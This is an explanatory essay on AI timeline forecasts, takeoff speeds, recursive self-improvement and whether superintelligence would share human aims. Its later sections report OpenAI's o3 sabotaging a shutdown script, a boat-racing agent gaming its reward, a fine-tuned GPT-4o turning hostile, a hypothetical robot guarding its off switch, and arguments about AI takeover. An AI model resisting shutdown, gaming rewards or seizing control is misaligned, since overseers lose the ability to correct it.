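In 1998, Bostrom made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, or by 2033. He estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second and calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He also made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. Supercomputers reached both figures on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower one by 2005, and the American supercomputer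 Summit passed the upper one in 2018. But in 2005 nobody had anything close to human-level AI, and the methods that later worked relied more on training large networks on text than on copying the brain. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had outlined a case for the date and that one could also make a case against it. He gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance.

Hardware forecasts predicted hardware fairly well and intelligence much less well, but the people who made them still did better than many doubters. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) asked ten technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil said 2029. Brooks changed the question to one about machines as intelligent and as conscious as people, and answered that it would take well over 100 years. Hanson said about a century if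 engineers managed to emulate brains, and two to four centuries if they did not. He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way. That implies 200 to 400 years if progress does not accelerate, an estimate that now looks far too long given progress since 2017.

In 2017, Marcus told IEEE Spectrum that machines might need 20 to 50 years to read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people, a narrower goal than general intelligence. The mathematics and game results of 2026 make that estimate look too cautious, though Marcus could still argue that machines are not yet as fluent as people.

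In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in such predictions. They used a collection of 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common forecast put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the statement, regardless of when the statement was made. They found little support for the theory that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes. The paper also concluded that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, which many writers have repeated, but this was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts discovered in 2016 that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and that a column about how people arrived at their predictions had been misread. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

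The 15-to-25-year pattern still holds after that correction, and it is a good reason to distrust round-number forecasts given without a method. It cannot show that AI will always be 20 years away, because a forecast that people repeat every decade can still eventually come true.

### Hinton and Christiano revise their judgement

Other forecasters, such as Hinton, use no formula. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years off, or even further. The abilities of language models had changed his mind, and he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that in November 2026 he estimated 3 to 10 years.

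In calendar years, Hinton's 2023 range runs from 2028 to 2043 and his 2026 range from 2029 to 2036. The early end has hardly moved. He has mainly dropped the late dates, which is a smaller change than the headlines suggest. His record on dates is mixed. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software now reads some kinds of scan very well, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

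Several news outlets credited Hinton in November 2026 with a warning that AI could take over within three years. That figure came from Christiano, who had spoken in Toronto the same week at the lectures named after Hinton. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează* quotes Hinton as saying that he had been telling people it might happen within ten years, and was terrified to hear Christiano say it might take only 18 months. He said he would pass this on to the government leaders he was about to address in Dublin. The two men's warnings are therefore not independent. A month earlier, according to Huxiu's *AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), Hinton had said that perhaps one or two years remained to prepare through regulation and safety testing, an estimate that did not include a date for superintelligence.

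Christiano's view has changed much more than Hinton's. In *Paul Christiano*, a 2023 podcast episode, Patel gave Christiano's estimates as a 15% chance of very advanced AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, and called them relatively modest. In October 2026 Christiano told BetaKit and other media that there was "a real chance", over the next six to 18 months, of AI systems that humanity would struggle to defeat if they turned against it. He pointed to recent advances in mathematics, a series of hacks by AI agents, and the prospect of AI speeding up its own development. He went further in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risks within six to 12 months.

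The 2023 figures and the October warning were about what machines would be able to do, while the Toronto warning was about machines actually taking control, which also requires them to act against people and succeed. Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, reports that Christiano put the three-year risk at roughly even odds if development went as fast as possible. He reportedly stressed that this was a subjective judgement, not based on a quantitative model or a history of similar cases. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's centre for AI standards, so he may well know things that outsiders do not, but they cannot check his reasoning the way they can check Moravec's.

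### Extrapolating from performance

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its forecasts partly on what AI systems can do. It relies heavily on METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), is a scenario in which AI outperforms the best human programmers in early 2027 and superintelligence follows by about the end of that year.

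A simplified version of the calculation starts from METR's figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If automating AI research requires tasks of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the task length must grow 167-fold, which takes 7.4 doublings. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimated in April 2026 that the length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. With a doubling time of four months, AI would reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2028. With the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, it would reach them in mid-2030. If the requirement is ten working years instead, the four-month doubling time gives the autumn of 2029.

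The project also considers a trend that speeds up, on the grounds that AI will help with its own development. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, starting from four months, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 27 months. Choosing a one-year or a ten-year task then hardly changes the predicted date, because the assumed acceleration already confines it to a narrow range. Critics of *AI 2027* attacked this feature of its model soon after publication.

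This method is more informative than Moravec's because measured performance is closer than chip prices to what people want to predict. But it assumes that long tasks with checkable results represent research as a whole, which the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues give reason to doubt. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The forecasts have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, moved to around 2030 by November 2025, and became earlier again in 2026 as the trend steepened.

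### What prominent thinkers now predict

The dates in the table come from statements made at different times, and the older ones may no longer reflect what the person thinks. Amodei's is from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Altman's is from a speech at an AI summit in New Delhi. Hassabis and Musk both spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bengio wrote on a blog and LeCun on X. Marcus made a public bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an interview to Patel.

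| Person | Statement made | Event predicted | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Human-level AI; people greatly enhanced by merging with AI | 2029; 2045 |
| Bostrom | 2017 | Human-level AI | Credible within "a small number of decades" |
| Hinton | November 2026 | AI more intelligent than people | 3 to 10 years |
| Bengio | August 2023 | Superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI better than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields | Possibly 1 to 2 years, possibly much longer |
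| Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of true superintelligence | Perhaps a couple of years |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% chance by 2030 |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any person; smarter than everyone combined | By the end of 2027; 2030 or 2031 |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, possibly much longer |
| Marcus | December 2024 | AI that can do eight of ten listed tasks | Not by the end of 2027 |
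| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade |

The company heads, who know most about unreleased systems but also sell them, give the earliest dates. Musk's dates deserve particular caution because in April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within two years, probably by the end of 2025. But the sceptics in the table no longer give much later dates. LeCun said in 2024 that he and Altman did not really disagree, because Altman's "few thousand days" to superintelligence meant between six and nine years, though he added that it could take much longer. The dispute is now less about which decade superintelligence will arrive in than about which method will produce it.

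### Surveys, panels and prediction sites

Asking many people reduces the influence of any one person's interests or temperament. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences since 2016, when 352 people responded, about a fifth of those contacted. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no serious disruption to science. Some respondents give the years by which they think the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others give the chance that it will happen within fixed numbers of years. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

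| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Respondents' forecast for when AI could do all tasks barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents have also tended to predict specific achievements too late. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school essay by around 2026, but ChatGPT could do so in 2022.

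The last two columns show how much the forecasts depend on the question. The 2023 answers are 69 years apart, yet a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably also do every job, since a job consists of tasks. AI Impacts asked both times what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers does not explain the gap. Respondents may have pictured isolated tasks for the first question and real surgeons or teachers for the second. A gap that large is evidence that most of them, though experts in machine learning, had no settled forecast of its progress, and that the wording of the questions helped to shape their answers.

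The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore asks both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. On its 2026 panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which they consider it as likely as not is later. FRI's demanding definition partly explains the late dates. It requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

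The panel may also expect AI to progress too slowly. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. FRI concluded in 2026 that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a large margin. People who have forecast elections and wars well may not do as well with a technology that improves this quickly.

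Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, give much earlier dates. In July 2026, roughly 1,800 forecasters on one question expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, while a similar number on another expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker version must pass a test of human-like conversation, do well on a university entrance exam in mathematics and learn an old video game. The stronger one must also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car from its instructions. A forecaster who expects software to advance faster than robotics could consistently hold both dates, so quoting either as "the date for AGI" is misleading unless the definition is given too.

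## How fast machines would move from human level to far beyond it

Knowing when AI will reach human level would not settle how soon superintelligence would follow. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called this transition a takeoff and classed it as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts days or less. Only a slow takeoff would give governments time to pass a law, see how it worked and amend it.

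### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom proposed that the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply almost all the effort. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.

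A simple equation for growth past the crossover is

dI/dt = kI^r,

where I is the system's intelligence (1 at human level), k sets the initial pace, and r depends on how effort and recalcitrance change as the system improves. Suppose effort rises in proportion to I. If recalcitrance stays the same, r is 1. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, r is 0.5, and if it falls in proportion to 1/I, r is 2. The table starts from I = 1 with k = 1 a year.

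| r | I after six months | I after one year | I after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 2 | Infinite | – |

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the last row means that growth continues until something outside the equation stops it. Values of r close to 1 give similar results at first. With r = 1.1, I reaches 2.87 after a year, only slightly more than with r = 1, but it becomes infinite after ten years.

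Much of the dispute about takeoff is over the value of r. The rest is over bottlenecks, which the equation leaves out by assuming that research needs only intelligence. If research also needs experiments that take months, or chips that nobody has made yet, r can fall as I rises.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low around human level. A system that had only just learned to read with understanding, for example, could quickly absorb much of what people have written. Language models have since trained on most of the public internet while still well below human level, so that particular jump is no longer available.

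### One system or a whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this question in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued from human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans build cities. He inferred that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. He also thought that AI would differ from every earlier source of progress because it could redesign itself, whereas evolution never redesigned its method of selection and scientists cannot rewire their brains. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with defining recursive self-improvement as a system improving its capacity to improve, as well as its performance at tasks. He concluded that a single project could go from obscurity to overpowering the rest of the world within weeks or less.

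Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. Growth therefore sped up more than 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. If a third transition were of similar size, the economy would double every few weeks or months. Hanson expected brain emulations to cause this third transition.

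Robin Hanson did not expect one project to take over, because in earlier transitions useful ideas leaked out and people traded with one another. He also saw intelligence as a large collection of separate skills and facts, so to take over, a lone project would have to invent more than everyone else combined. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an AI would have little need to trade for things it could invent, and that AI systems with different designs might be unable to use each other's knowledge.

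Hanson has so far been closer to right about where progress happens. The leading systems come from companies that spend billions on chips and train on the writing of millions of people, and their rivals are not far behind. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by four months. Yudkowsky has been closer on generality, since a single type of neural network now translates, writes code and proves theorems. The gap between leaders and rivals could also still widen. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

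### Christiano's definition and the olympiad

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the current growth rate of about 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even in Christiano's slow takeoff, world output would grow faster than ever before.

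He expected takeoff to be slow in this sense because, before anyone builds an AI that can double output in a year, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that is worth a great deal of money. He answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting them for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear abruptly once selection began to favour it. Companies, by contrast, try to make every version of an AI system useful.

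Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this at length in 2021, in conversations that MIRI published. They had trouble finding a bet that would separate their views because both expected similar events until late in the process. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of gold-medal performance by 2025 and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025.

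The two systems that reached the gold standard in July 2025 each solved five of the six problems and failed on the last and hardest. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought a gold-standard result unlikely, but Yudkowsky made the better forecast because he gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had found their views equally plausible should now favour Yudkowsky's by roughly two to one, which is a modest shift.

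Christiano's warning in November 2026 of a possible AI takeover within three years doesn't fit easily with his 2018 forecast. Output would have to grow by about 25% a year for three years, after one year of ordinary growth, to double in the four years to late 2029. If output grew more slowly than that and the takeover happened anyway, events would look more like Yudkowsky's picture, in which machines become powerful enough to take control before they have much effect on the economy.

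### The case for an explosion driven by software

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) assesses the evidence that recursive self-improvement could soon take hold. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Greaves and Clark, along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The three company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to Infocom. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. It focuses on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

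The process they describe starts when AI systems become as good as experts at AI research. If the systems cost no more to run than today's, one leading company would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The automated researchers would find more efficient methods, so the same chips could run more of these researchers, or better ones. Even at the current rate of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

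Some of this automation is already under way. Anthropic reported that its models completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. But GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

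Whether automation would lead to an explosion depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this by the "returns to research effort", roughly the percentage by which AI software improves for each 1% increase in research effort. (They also call it r, but it is not the exponent in the equation above, though the dividing line is 1 for both.) If research is fully automated, progress accelerates when the returns are above 1 and fades when they are below 1. In a 2025 Epoch AI article, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months.

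Those are large conditions, and the authors acknowledge that the data are limited and the models simplified. They are most uncertain about computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and if these tests must grow as fast as the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, but nobody knows how far that will work.

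Time and data could also slow progress. A large training run can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a program can check the answers. AI research has some of the same advantage, but a model learning biology may have to wait for laboratory results.

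### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress can slow even when research is fully automated, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. This contradicts Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power.

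Their test multiplies three numbers and checks whether the result exceeds 1:

1. The return to research. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort has brought about the same percentage increase in efficiency. The return is therefore about 1, lower than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.
2. The proportion by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
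3. The effect of efficiency on that score, for which the estimate is 6.5. In practical terms, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points.

The second number is unknown. For the product to exceed 1, that number must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score has recently raised programmers' productivity by around 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure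 an overestimate, because the engineers were judging their own work. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the period may understate its current value.

A figure of 9% gives a product of about 0.6. As in Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear fission, a process with a product below 1 cannot sustain itself, but it can still amplify progress from other sources. Each gain from new chips or extra staff leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, which adds up to about 2.5 times the original gain. AI could therefore more than double the speed of AI research without starting an explosion.

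Acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose that training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computing needs to zero, total efficiency would only double, because the other stage would need as much as before. The paper calls these temporary accelerations growth spurts. It predicts that AI will help most with work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster, and less with devising new model designs.

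Computing power could become the main constraint on the speed of AI progress. In 2024, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development went to experiments, and 10% to final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay a singularity even after full automation.

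The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. An economy growing at 3% a year cannot finance that for long unless AI makes it grow faster. Local opposition can also slow this growth. Developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

Chan's group and Cunningham's group both think that AI has not yet crossed the threshold but is probably getting closer to it. They disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, differing mainly in emphasis and in how much weight they give to estimates based on little data.

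### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object that people take time to put a better model to use after a laboratory builds it. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, separates inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from the slow process by which people and institutions change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines arranged around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

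Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. Outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital that used it has good reason to test the next program thoroughly, however intelligent that program is. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much of the knowledge organisations rely on isn't written down, so AI systems would have to acquire it through use in the real world, at the pace that safety and regulation allow.

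Business surveys support them so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Those answers show no sign of takeoff by Christiano's measure.

However, slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow a feedback loop inside an AI company. Anthropic's researchers can use a new model without first persuading a hospital or redesigning a factory. Cunningham's group therefore thinks a "narrow" acceleration, in software and other work that is easy to check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right about most of the economy even if machines far surpassed people at AI research.

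Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. But they add that some harms don't depend on people adopting a new technology. A virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

### What the laboratories have reported since

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this figure and reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of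 the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports much higher figures from Anthropic's staff. Those who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is above the ninefold gain implied by the threshold in Cunningham's calculation, but the internal model is newer than Opus 4.8 and probably scores higher, so the gain per point is unknown. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them quickly in informal polls and a person's output can rise much more than a whole company's.

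Even the twofold estimate depends on which models one counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out that METR's figure falls to 1.4 with every developer's models included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, a possibility that only the unreleased models rule out. An acceleration may also have other causes. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

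Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

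Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its research has changed quickly. In August it told the public that AI had sped up the work, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this decision on the models it expects to build. Anthropic assessed, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

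The pace of AI research could double and the feedback could still be too weak to sustain itself. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will compound is disputed. People also remain involved at every stage. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

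In a lecture on 10 November, Christiano put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, but cautioned that the data behind the estimate were weak, Infobae reports. One reason was his belief that AI had achieved more in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. According to BetaKit (2026), he acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power. An AI can attempt a proof without training a new model, but it often has to train one to test an idea in machine learning.

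## Whether a superintelligence would share human aims

How worrying a fast takeoff is depends on what the resulting machines would try to do. In a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom gave the standard reasons for doubting that they would share human aims, and he built much of his 2014 book on those reasons. He defended two theses, one about which goals an intelligent machine could have and the other about how it would pursue them.

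### Orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand exactly why people object to its turning the planet's metal into paperclips and still treat their objections as an obstacle. The thesis is easier to accept because Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends.

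Some people doubt the thesis because they think a sufficiently rational mind would recognise that certain goals are wrong. The journalist Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, describes an online alignment seminar where many participants thought that rational agents must always optimise outcomes. He prefers Immanuel Kant's rule that one should always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. Kant thought morality bound every rational being, so if he was right, a fully rational superintelligence might obey it. Bostrom replies that a machine could lack whatever kind of reason leads to morality and still be extremely good at predicting and planning, which is enough to make it dangerous.

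Language models now provide some evidence about how intelligence and aims are related. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, while the original almost never did. It was still capable, so its apparent aims had changed far more than its intelligence. But the aims didn't vary freely, since learning one bad habit made the model's character worse in general, perhaps because the two go together in the human writing it had learned from. Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, so someone could accept it and still expect nearly every machine that people actually build to be friendly.

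### Instrumental convergence

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those goals would help them achieve almost any final goal. As Russell puts it, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Clark's examples are staying switched on, protecting one's objectives from change, acquiring resources and becoming more capable. An agent could pursue all of these without fear or ambition.

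A modest goal does not obviously avoid the problem. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk by Yudkowsky, describes a robot whose task is to fill a cauldron. It scores 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The robot can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it has a reason to keep adding water even after the water reaches the top, since this slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. An off switch adds another difficulty. The robot has a reason to keep people away from the switch if being off earns it less than finishing the task, and to press the switch itself if being off earns more.

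A toy calculation shows why the thesis covers so many goals. Suppose that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on keeps ten others possible. For a goal chosen at random, each of the eleven outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so ten goals in eleven favour staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But developers do not choose goals at random, and no real system plans perfectly. In 2024 the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow concluded that the argument supports only part of Bostrom's list. He found that an agent with random desires would tend to keep those desires and to leave itself more choices later, but he found no similar tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. He thought the argument gave weak support at best to predictions of catastrophe.

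Tests on real systems are hard to interpret too. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs even when told to let the shutdown happen. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with a clear instruction that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the sabotage disappeared. This suggests confusion between two instructions more than a settled aim of survival.

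### The wish to dominate

LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker think that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that the two go together in humans because both evolved in a competitive species, and that solving problems doesn't require a desire for power. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, made a similar case. LeCun has often cited orangutans, which are highly intelligent but live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling one another.

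Both men in effect rely on orthogonality, the idea that intelligence can go with any goal and so doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate. On that point they agree with Bostrom. But a machine that doesn't value control could still take it as a means to some dull end. When Russell raised this in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, LeCun replied that designers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. His confidence therefore rests far more on what engineers can do than on the nature of intelligence.

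Pinker also found it implausible that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world but too foolish to understand what people meant by their instructions. He was largely right about understanding, as language models now usually grasp what a person means by a loosely worded request. But a machine can understand an intention without acting on it, so the important question now is whether training can make machines do what people want.

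### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, say that no one knows how to make a superintelligence share human aims. They claim in their 2025 book that if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone dies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares begin with the claim that AI systems are grown rather than built. When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code and correct them. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares tells the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI developers instead set up an automatic process that adjusts trillions of numbers, trillions of times, until the machine can hold a conversation. The developers understand that process, but not why the resulting numbers produce the machine's behaviour.

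Training rewards behaviour without settling the aims behind it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an early case, in which researchers trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

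In that case the designers had picked the wrong score. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even the right score would not be enough, and they compare AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people a liking for sugar and sex. Once people could make artificial sweeteners and contraceptives, they satisfied those likings without the effects that had led evolution to favour them. An AI system might likewise behave well throughout training and then, once it had more options, pursue something nobody intended.

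According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a superintelligence that did not share human aims would take resources that people need to live, even if it hated no one. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would also win any conflict, so nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, whereas engineers can normally learn from their failures. The two compare the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repair. They conclude that governments should ban the technology by treaty.

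Yudkowsky and Soares also treat disagreement among experts as a warning sign. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on their book's website, they compare AI to an imaginary bomb that physicists could grow without knowing how it worked. In most fields, disagreement about basic principles is reassuring because people who don't understand a dangerous device can't build it, but it isn't reassuring if they can grow one anyway. They accept that disagreement does not prove their thesis, and one would equally expect it if they were wrong and the field was merely young.

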